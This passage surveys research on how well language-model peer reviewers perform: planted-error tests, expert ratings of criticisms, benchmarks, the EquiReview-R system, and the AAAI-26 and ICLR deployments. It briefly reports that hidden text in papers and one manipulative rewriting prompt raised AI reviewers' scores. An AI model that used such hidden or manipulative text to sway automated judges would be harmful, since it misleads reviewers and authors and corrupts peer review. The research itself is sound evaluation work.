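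Planted errors also tend to contradict the rest of the paper. If a researcher changes 2.25 to 2.5 in an abstract, the correct number is still in the results. Authors who make a real mistake usually believe it and write the rest of the paper to match. If some test data leaked into a model's training data, the abstract, tables and conclusion could all report the same inflated accuracy, and a reviewer would have to suspect the procedure without seeing any contradiction.

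Language models write most of these errors, which may make the errors even easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues warn that other language models may readily notice them. In a check of 50 contradictions by Teo and colleagues, human raters found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. An awkward sentence could draw a reviewer's attention even if the reviewer hadn't followed the argument.

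Omissions avoid some of these problems, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 of his 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. A careful reviewer should ask, because authors who test many measures and report only the successful ones can make chance results look real. But systems can also get credit for catching omissions by requesting more information about everything. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in its best run, and Litvak didn't check how many were correct.

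Teo and colleagues also tested Multi-Layered Review on real errors, using papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a comment explaining why. It raised a problem similar to the one in the comment in 26% of cases and the exact problem in 16%, far below its rate for contradictions in main claims. Among the earlier systems, AgentReview did best at raising a similar problem (18%), and the AI Scientist's reviewer did best at raising the exact one (9%).

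The difference between planted and natural errors can't account for all of this drop. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers. Some of the authors' comments were also too vague to match. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and when a review questioned the proof of that lemma, the judge did not count it as an exact match. Still, this is the most direct evidence that success on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

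Dycke and Gurevych argue that the tests are more informative when a system fails. In their view, a reviewer that ignores broken reasoning under controlled conditions will also miss it in real papers, while one that passes may still fail in practice. Their argument is reasonable for errors of the same kind, but a system that misses subtle contradictions could still be good at noticing a missing comparison or an unsuitable dataset.

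### Changes that leave the science alone

Harmless edits test whether a reviewer responds to things it should ignore. In Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, such edits barely changed most systems' average scores but changed the reviews' content a great deal. Of all the distinct statements in DeepReviewer's reviews of the original and edited papers, only 27% appeared in both. The most stable set-up, a plain prompt to GPT-4o-mini, reached 57%. The program that matched the statements was right about 78% of the time, so these figures are approximate. Even so, an author who corrected a few spellings could get a substantially different list of criticisms.

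Changing the authors' names and institutions had no such effect in Alharbi's study. Qwen's average score was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious institutions and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores were just as stable. But the obscure institutions were invented, so the result may not apply to real universities with a poor reputation.

Rewriting papers raised their scores from automated reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions without new experiments or human supervision. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the papers before and after the rewriting. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model. The increase was statistically significant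 (p < 0.001) in nearly every combination, and more scores rose than fell for every reviewing model.

An average gain of 0.45 points is equivalent to 45 papers in 100 gaining one point while the rest stay unchanged. A gain of that size could decide a borderline case if a conference relied on AI scores. Baumann and colleagues write that rewriting also raises a paper's chance of acceptance, but the experiment measured only AI scores, not the decisions of human reviewers and area chairs.

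Some of the gain may be deserved. ICLR asks reviewers to judge presentation, and a clearer paper is easier to check. A reviewer who understands an experiment better after the rewrite may reasonably raise the score, even though the experiment is the same. The rewritten papers also contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", which can make a claim more accurate if the original was too strong.

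Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting catered to the AI reviewer's preferences rather than improving the paper's substance. Their best evidence is that it also added emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and sometimes interpretations that the results didn't support. Those changes make a paper worse, so a careful reviewer should lower the score. One of the four sets of instructions also explicitly aimed to manipulate the reviewer, so the average of 0.45 doesn't measure only the value of better prose.

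Word counts can't show how much of the gain came from each kind of change. Experts could score both versions for soundness and presentation separately, without knowing which was which. If they found that only presentation improved, an AI reviewer that also raised its soundness score would be wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the safest conclusion is that a paper's wording can influence its AI score and that an unknown part of this influence is unjustified. Text hidden in papers has also shifted AI reviewers' scores, and any gain from it is undeserved.

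## Expert judgements of individual criticisms

Planted errors can be used to test whether a reviewer notices definite mistakes, but many useful review comments concern questions with no definite answer. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore left novelty, significance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments out of their benchmark. Researchers have to ask experts in the field to evaluate comments on such matters.

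For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and automated reviews of 82 papers. The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, and all appeared in *Nature* or related journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*.

### A three-step rating

The human reviews were the first reports by the journals' own reviewers, up to three per paper. The automated reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model ran as an agent that could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the agents couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. Scientists from the paper's own subfield then rated every criticism in three steps:

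1. **Correctness.** Is the main point right and clearly stated? Any doubt made the criticism incorrect, and the rating ended there.
2. **Significance.** A correct criticism scored 2 if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it was minor but worth keeping (a typo, for example), and 0 if the review would be better without it.
3. **Evidence.** If the criticism scored at least 1, did the reviewer support it well enough?

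A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. This is a stricter test than ordinary precision, which counts any real flaw.

The automated reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and were told to leave out minor points. They made 4.2 on average. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8.

### Better on the combined measure, worse on correctness

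After rating a paper's reviews, each expert also named the best and worst human reviewer. These are the averages over papers:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
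| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human reviewer on the combined measure (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. But 14–18% of the models' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's.

The number of ratings that passed each step explains GPT-5.2's lead:

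| | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 (94%) | 384 (87%) |
| Also significant | 570 (50%) | 260 (59%) |
| Also with enough evidence | 544 (48%) | 259 (59%) |

The human reviewer scored higher on correctness but lower on significance, which the experts agreed on least. Two experts independently rated every criticism for 27 of the papers. They gave the same rating 60% of the time for significance, 86% for correctness and 88% for evidence.

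Even the 86% agreement overstates how reliable the experts are, because most criticisms are correct and two experts who nearly always say "correct" will usually agree. Of the 908 criticisms rated by two experts, 165 were called incorrect by at least one expert, but only 36 by both. A single expert's verdict that a criticism is wrong is therefore weak evidence, though averages over hundreds of ratings are more reliable.

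Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a stricter standard for the automated reviewers. It probably helped them on this measure, which is a share, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typos, and the human reviewers had no reason to. A top-rated human review contained about 5.0 fully positive criticisms and a GPT-5.2 review about 2.4, with similar numbers of incorrect ones (about 0.7 and 0.5). So an author would get about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer, along with many more minor ones. A fairer comparison would use only each human reviewer's five most important criticisms.

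The experts also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, so the best human reviewer still came out slightly ahead overall. GPT-5.2's review was judged at least as good as the lowest-rated human's in 73.4% of cases. The experts knew which reviews were automated, which could have biased them in either direction.

### New points and repeated points

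An automated reviewer also made 27% of the criticisms in a typical human review, and another human reviewer made 26%. About a quarter of the automated criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The experts rated 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct and 48% fully positive.

The automated reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one model with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans. Much of this difference comes from the number of criticisms each reviewer made. For example, if two reviewers share two points and each makes four criticisms, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5%), but if each makes nine, 2 of 81 match (2.5%).

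Still, two shared points out of four is more repetitive than two out of nine, and experts complained about the repetition. For example, one paper presented a machine learning method for simulating atoms and compared a version trained on 133 examples with an older method trained on 133,500. All three models criticized this comparison. Together, the models made 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so a conference that replaced its human reviewers with them would lose about half of the criticisms authors now receive.

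### Three recurring weaknesses

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the experts' critical comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the automated reviewers. They say that humans don't share these weaknesses, but they didn't sort the comments on human reviews in the same way. Some experts noted that a human reviewer had made a similar mistake, such as failing to read work cited in the paper under review.

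The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was weak knowledge of a subfield's conventions. In a paper on farming and biodiversity, the main factors in the models explained 5% to 36% of the variation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that this was too weak to support global projections. The expert answered that 36% is impressive in ecology, where the data are very noisy. Both may be right, since a result that is good for ecology can still be a poor basis for predicting species losses of up to 89%.

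Conventions can also be bad, so some of the 54 comments may be reasonable criticisms of a whole field. One expert conceded that a practice Gemini had criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. But a reviewer who doesn't know the convention can't tell the authors whether they have made an unusual mistake or followed common practice.

Another 37 comments concerned reviewers that lost track of long material and said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The expert pointed to an equation and eight lines of text where the authors corrected it.

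The agents summarised their earlier work when a session became too long, and Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to details lost in the summaries. If they are right, the agents' design is partly at fault, and developers could reduce the errors by having the agent search the paper again before calling anything missing. But they didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every case. For example, Gemini wrote that a paper on brain scanning didn't describe its imaging methods, apparently because the description had no heading.

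The third weakness was inflating minor issues. GPT-5.2 wrote a full criticism about what the expert recognised as a typo in a figure caption, where 1,000 should have been 100. The expert thought pointing out the typo would have been enough. The prompt called for quotations as evidence, a comment of five to seven sentences on each, and at least five citations per review. This format probably contributed to the problem by making even a typo look like a serious flaw.

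A related complaint was that reviews included demands that authors could not meet. One criticism generated by Claude Opus 4.5 was that a study of brain disorders relied on gene data from healthy donors. The expert agreed that this was a limitation but thought the authors could only acknowledge it in the paper.

Most of the comments on conventions and harshness concern criticisms that were true but overstated. An automated check for truth alone would not flag them.

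### How far the findings apply to machine learning

None of the 82 papers came from a machine learning conference, but several applied machine learning to science. One reported that its system for predicting how proteins interact beat the strongest competitor by 8 to 13%. GPT-5.2 read the code and found that the researchers had used the test data to choose the best version of the model, which tends to inflate results. The expert confirmed this. An automated reviewer could find the same mistake in a conference paper if the submission included code.

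The tendency to say that things are missing probably carries over too, since Goyal and colleagues reported it in DeepReviewer's reviews. Weak knowledge of the field's conventions is still a problem, but it may matter less because language models have learned from a great deal of machine learning text, including public reviews. One expert dismissed a criticism because every method tested on the same benchmark had the same limitation. Another, discussing a paper that used machine learning on medical records, doubted that the field still cared much about statistical rigour. If that expert is right, the automated reviewer was applying a better standard than the field does.

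The study's comparison with human reviewers is the finding least likely to apply to machine learning conferences. Journal editors choose specialists for each paper, while large conferences rely on many newcomers, so an automated reviewer might compare more favourably at a conference. But journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study provides little evidence about how well automated reviewers recognise papers that deserve rejection, which make up most submissions to a conference such as ICLR.

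### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues used the ratings to build PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers for testing new reviewers without another 469 hours of expert work. Recall is the share of fully positive human criticisms that the automated reviewer also makes. Precision is the share of its own criticisms that an LLM judge considers fully positive, and F1 combines the two. These are the results for ten of the twelve models they tested, each limited to five criticisms:

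| Underlying model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 29.7% | 43.7% | 4.4 |
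| Kimi K2.6 | 74.4% | 28.8% | 41.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% | 3.3 |

All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the table doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both newer models made fewer criticisms, which lowers recall.

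The limit on the number of criticisms matters as much as the choice of model. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, GPT-5.4 made 7.4 criticisms per paper, and its recall rose to 42.3% without a loss of precision. Its F1 score rose from 41.4% to 58.6%, which is higher than the F1 score of any model in the table.

The precision figures are probably too high. The experts rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, but its precision on the benchmark is 88.9% for nearly the same papers. The two figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark's judge therefore seems more lenient than the experts, and more lenient towards some models than others.

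Kim and colleagues tested three possible judges on the 908 double-rated criticisms. Each judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. But on significance, the judges agreed with one another much more than with any expert, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the experts'.

The researchers also examined GPT-5.4's 54 errors in judging correctness. In 41 of them, it rejected a valid criticism, usually because the paper answered part of the objection. For example, a human reviewer complained that the protein paper had no ablation study to support its explanation of why the system worked. GPT-5.4 rejected this criticism because the paper compared several versions of the system. Both experts sided with the reviewer, since those comparisons didn't isolate the contribution of each kind of information. In the other 13 errors, GPT-5.4 accepted an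 incorrect criticism. Ten of these criticisms came from automated reviewers, and their precise technical language may have made them more convincing.

### Kinds of defect and usefulness to authors

Other researchers have asked people to label what is wrong with a review. In 2024, Du and others published a catalogue of 23 kinds of defect, based on expert labelling of human and machine reviews of language-processing papers. Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, merged these into six kinds for machine-written reviews:

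- misreading the paper
- giving authors no way to act on a criticism
- overlooking relevant evidence in the paper
- hostile or dismissive language
- double standards
- claims without support

In Duan and Li's study, eighteen experienced reviewers labelled 1,800 machine-written reviews of 50 ICLR 2025 papers. But the labels can't show how common each defect is in ordinary use, because Duan and Li had instructed the models to write two-thirds of the reviews badly, for example by misreading trends in figures.

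They used the labels to train a detector that checks a review's claims against the paper and the literature, looks for suggestions the authors could act on, and flags bias and hostility. On 90 reviews that a model not used in training wrote of new papers, the detector correctly classified 90% as deficient or acceptable. Calling every review acceptable would have been right 69% of the time. The detector found about three-quarters of the deficient reviews and raised few false alarms.

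The 69% also means that the experts considered only 28 of the 90 reviews deficient, although 60 came from models instructed to write badly. Some models may not have followed the instructions, or the experts may have missed some defects. None of the six kinds covers a failure to mention a serious flaw, so a polite and accurate review that overlooks a broken proof could count as acceptable.

RevUtil (2025) examines how useful review comments are to authors, using human labels of 1,430 comments for actionability, grounding, verifiability and helpfulness. Machine-written reviews generally scored lower than human ones. This result is less favourable than that of Kim and colleagues, possibly because the models were older. As with the human ratings of ProReviewer, a comment can score well on these qualities and still be wrong. Surveys that ask participants whether AI reviews helped them, such as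 the one at the AAAI-26 conference, have the same limitation.

### Missing flaws and over-criticism

Making more criticisms may only slightly reduce the number of flaws a system misses. On PeerReview Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer than five criticisms per paper and had a recall of 39.0%. Within OpenAIReview, the same model made 18.6 per paper, but recall rose only to 41.0% and precision fell from 71.5% to 57.6%. Recall doesn't count flaws that only the system found, but an author would still have to read four times as many comments to get slightly more of the points that experts valued in human reviews.

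In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that missed flaws and over-criticism need opposite corrections, so searching for more flaws helps only with the first. If a review overlooks a missing comparison, the system should add a criticism. If a review claims that test data leaked into training when the paper documents a clean split, the system should remove or narrow the claim.

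Their system, EquiReview-R, therefore revises the existing criticisms before looking for new ones. It starts with a long review from another system, E3, which tries to miss as little as possible. It then works in four stages:

1. **Revision.** For each criticism, the system records the alleged flaw, its place in the paper, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the question. It then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the criticism, or marks it as unresolved.
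2. **Search.** The system looks for missed flaws in two ways. One search reads the paper without the review, so that the review can't narrow its attention. The other has the revised review and looks at aspects of the paper that it doesn't cover.
3. **Merging.** The system adds valid new criticisms and combines duplicates.
4. **Stopping.** It declares the review finished, requests another round, or refers an unresolved question to a person.

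Suppose the first review alleges that the authors used test data to choose their model. A statement that they split the data properly isn't enough to dismiss this, since they could still have looked at the test results. The system has to find where the paper explains how they chose the model. If the explanation rules out the use of test data, the system removes the allegation from the review but keeps it in a history that people can inspect. If the paper is unclear, the system narrows the allegation to a request for the missing explanation. The system is not allowed to hide an unresolved question that could undermine the paper's main claims.

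Zhang and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{over}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{miss}}\le\alpha,\quad C_{\text{stop}}\ge c_0,\quad \text{Cov}(S^{*})\ge\text{Cov}(S_0)-\epsilon$$

*L*_over is 1 if the final review contains at least one major criticism that the system should have removed or substantially narrowed, and 0 otherwise. *R*_miss is the risk that a review declared finished has missed a major flaw or left one unresolved, and α is the highest acceptable risk, here 10%. *C*_stop, the share of reviews declared finished, must be at least *c*₀, so the system can't avoid risk by never declaring a review finished. The last condition allows coverage of known flaws to fall by at most a small amount ε from the first review *S*₀ to the final review *S*\*, so the system can't succeed just by deleting criticisms.

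They tested the system on 271 AI papers that they hadn't used in development. Since EquiReview-R needs about three times as many model calls as E3, they also ran a version of E3 with a matching amount of computation:

| System | Papers with major over-criticism | Papers with a major flaw missed or unresolved | Known flaws covered | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 95.4% | 17.6 |
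| E3 with matched computation | 17.3% | 13.7% | 96.1% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 8.1% | 12.5% | 95.1% | 12.9 |

Major over-criticism fell by 7.4 percentage points, from 42 papers to 22, while coverage fell by only 0.3 points. The extra computation made E3's reviews longer without reducing over-criticism, so the improvement comes from how EquiReview-R uses it. Removing the revision stage raised the over-criticism rate to 14.2%, and removing either search raised the share of papers with a missed or unresolved flaw to about 17%.

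A controlled test also compared EquiReview-R with E3 on papers with planted flaws and on clean versions. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the flaws and raised false criticisms in 3.3% of the clean papers. E3 with matched computation found 96.7% of the flaws but raised false criticisms in 10.8% of the clean papers.

Under the stopping rule, 142 of the 271 reviews counted as finished, and 8 of these (5.6%) had missed a major flaw or left one unresolved. Allowing for chance, Zhang and colleagues put the true risk at no more than 9.9%, just within their limit. For the other 129 papers, an author or area chair would still get the revised review, with a list of open questions.

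The list of known flaws came largely from automated reviewers, so covering 95% of it doesn't mean that the system finds nearly every flaw in a paper. The over-criticism rate counts only major criticisms, so a system could still fill a review with typos whose importance it overstates. The 12.9 criticisms per paper are also many more than the five in Kim and colleagues' study.

No human experts took part in the evaluation. Two GPT-5.6 models judged the criticisms, and a third settled the 30% of cases where they disagreed. The judges agreed fairly well on whether a criticism was valid (0.74) but less well on whether it was important (0.52). All three models come from one family, so they may make the same mistakes.

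GPT-5.4, an earlier model in the series, often rejected valid criticisms because the paper answered part of them. A revision stage that looks for evidence against each criticism could delete valid ones for the same reason. This would be particularly hard to notice if the judge made the same mistake, because it would count the deletions as improvements. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the system with specialists and with judges from other model families before anyone uses it for real reviews.

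## AI reviews at machine learning conferences

Every paper that reached full review at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,977 such papers. Totals above 30,000 include thousands of initial submissions that never reached full review and so never got an AI review.

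The AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and didn't replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers to reject after the first phase. Only authors whose papers passed that phase could reply, so a mistaken criticism could count against a paper before its authors could correct it.

### How the AAAI-26 system worked

The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and reviewed each paper in four steps:

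1. A text-recognition model converted the PDF into text with readable equations and tables, because GPT-5 had misread both in early trials. GPT-5 then received both versions.
2. GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages, which covered its story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports them), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
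3. It combined its findings into a draft, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and revised it.
4. A second model, o4-mini, looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities. People then read the reviews that it flagged.

Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. The search instructions excluded preprints, so the system could miss recent work that undermined a claim of novelty. Invented references were rare. A checking program flagged 10 of the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews, and Biswas and colleagues found only one real mistake, a paper listed under the wrong venue.

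They also tested the system on planted errors. GPT-5.4 made 783 altered copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, each with one error, and a judge model checked whether the reviews identified it:

| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
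| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stages helped, although the full system also used far more computation than the single prompt, and the test didn't count false alarms. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors in its category, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews, so the system lost some correct findings when it condensed its notes.

### What authors and reviewers thought

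Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both human and AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents marked their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
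|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Was thorough | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Made technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

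A longer list of criticisms could produce nearly all of these differences, because it would include more real errors in the paper, more new points, more trivia and more mistakes by the AI. In written comments, respondents complained that the reviews were too long and focused too much on minor issues. But their most frequent complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly.

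The size of the AI reviews' lead is uncertain, partly because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, the overall averages would favour the AI reviews even if each group thought the two kinds equally good. This can't fully explain the lead, because Biswas and colleagues analysed each group separately and found that the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors.

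Respondents also knew which reviews the AI had written. Only the human reviews came with ratings, which gives rejected authors more reason to resent the human reviews. But authors of accepted papers also found the AI reviews more thorough, so resentment doesn't fully explain that result either.

About 54% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. This suggests that most AI reviews had little influence on decisions, but the pilot can't establish that because every paper received an AI review, which left no control group.

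### AI comments on human reviews at ICLR 2025

A year earlier, ICLR had tested a more limited use of AI in a randomised trial. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read a paper and a human review of it, then sent the reviewer private comments. The researchers designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points, not to add new ones. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

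The system called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, five times. Two calls generated comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then checked the result. Reviewers received the comments about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore them.

The system commented on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the system sent no comments on 2,692 reviews that it considered good enough or on 829 others for which its comments had failed the tests. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all the reviews selected for comments would be 22.4%. The comments therefore raised the share of revised reviews by at least 13 percentage points.

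Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. The sample included only reviews whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result applies only to reviewers who follow the suggestions. Most didn't. Reviewers adopted about 12,000 of nearly 70,000 suggestions overall, and the trial found no significant effect on acceptance rates.

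Nearly all the comments asked reviewers to be more specific. The system seldom pointed out a misunderstanding, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that showed the reviewer was wrong. So the trial is good evidence that AI can make reviews more specific, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' criticisms became more accurate.

Some of the published examples also show that making a comment more specific can have drawbacks as well as benefits. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. After receiving feedback from the system that the paper already had results for a Llama 2 model, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The authors got a clearer question, but answering it would take a new experiment. Another reviewer complained that a paper on image classification ignored other visual tasks,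 then pasted in the system's two suggested questions word for word, so the AI wrote part of the review.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Many reviewers use language models outside any official system. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, classified 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In a similar test on reviews for the 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT's release, Pangram classified nearly all of them as fully human-written.

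The 21% is an estimate. Dudík and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often mistook human reviews polished by a language model for machine-written ones. Some of the reviews Pangram flagged may therefore contain a person's judgements in a model's wording. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models, so an AI-written review didn't necessarily break the rules.

#### How similar the reviews are

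Baumann and colleagues used Pangram's labels to test whether AI-written reviews are more alike than others. They had an OpenAI model convert each review into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. The similarity of two reviews with embeddings *r* and *r′* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(r,r')=\frac{r\cdot r'}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert}$$

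Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. Baumann and colleagues averaged this score over pairs of reviews of different papers and got 0.486 for fully AI-written reviews and 0.467 for all the others.

They measured the size of the difference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. Here *d* is 0.29, which is usually considered small. If the values follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a random pair of AI-written reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The result is still highly statistically significant because the AI-written reviews alone form more than 100 million pairs.

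The effect was much larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers. The last column gives the same kind of percentage, calculated from *d*:

| Comparison | AI reviews | Other or human reviews | *d* | AI pair more alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Simulated Claude reviews, different papers | 0.553 | 0.470 | 1.41 | 84% |
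| Simulated GPT-5.1 reviews, different papers | 0.646 | 0.470 | 3.55 | 99% |
| Simulated reviews, same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 | 1.47 | 85% |

The gap for GPT-5.1 is about nine times the gap in the real reviews. The simulation used a single prompt, while real reviewers presumably used different models and prompts and sometimes added their own notes. The real comparison may also understate the effect, because the "other" reviews include many that people wrote with some AI help.

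An embedding reflects style as well as content, so similar embeddings don't prove that two reviews raise the same objections. But the criticisms themselves also seem repetitive. The real-world effect rose to 0.35 when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. In the simulation, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Experts who rated AI criticisms of journal papers for Kim and colleagues also complained of repetition.

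#### Scores and decisions

The evidence for inflated scores also comes from simulated reviewers. On the same 60 papers, GPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found similar inflation on another 50 ICLR 2026 papers. The average score was 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

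A conference could subtract the inflation from AI scores, so it matters more whether the scores separate good papers from bad ones. In Fichtl and colleagues' test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human scores, while the two open models' scores had almost no correlation with them. Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.15 between their AI reviewers and humans. The two studies used different prompts and models, so a low correlation in one set-up is weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

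Baumann and colleagues tested how well the ratings in real reviews predicted ICLR's decisions. For each of the 8,015 papers with at least one fully AI-written review and at least one other review, they averaged the AI and human ratings separately. The AUC, the share of pairs of accepted and rejected papers in which the accepted paper has the higher rating, was 0.82 for the human ratings and 0.71 for the AI ones.

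Part of this gap probably arises because the human averages included more ratings, which made them less noisy. Papers had about four reviews each, and only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-written, so the human average usually combined two or three ratings, while the AI average was often a single rating. A fairer test would compare one AI rating with one randomly chosen human rating for each paper.

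Human ratings also have an advantage because they help determine the decision, and an area chair who suspects that a chatbot wrote a review may give it less weight. The AUC therefore shows that AI-written reviews agreed less with ICLR's decisions, but it doesn't show that they were worse judgements of the papers.

### Changes in what reviews discuss

If reviewers rely on language models, the content of reviews should change as the models spread. Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes in 188,198 reviews from ICLR 2017–2025 and NeurIPS 2016–2024 (*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, 2026). They labelled sentences by aspect, such as clarity or originality, using a version of the program that Yuan and colleagues had trained for this task.

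After ChatGPT appeared, reviews devoted more sentences to summarising the paper, and after 2023 they discussed originality less often. The increase in summary was especially large among reviewers who reported the lowest confidence. Reviews that seemed to involve AI were longer than the rest, summarised more and discussed originality less. This fits the complaint at AAAI-26 that AI reviews judge novelty poorly.

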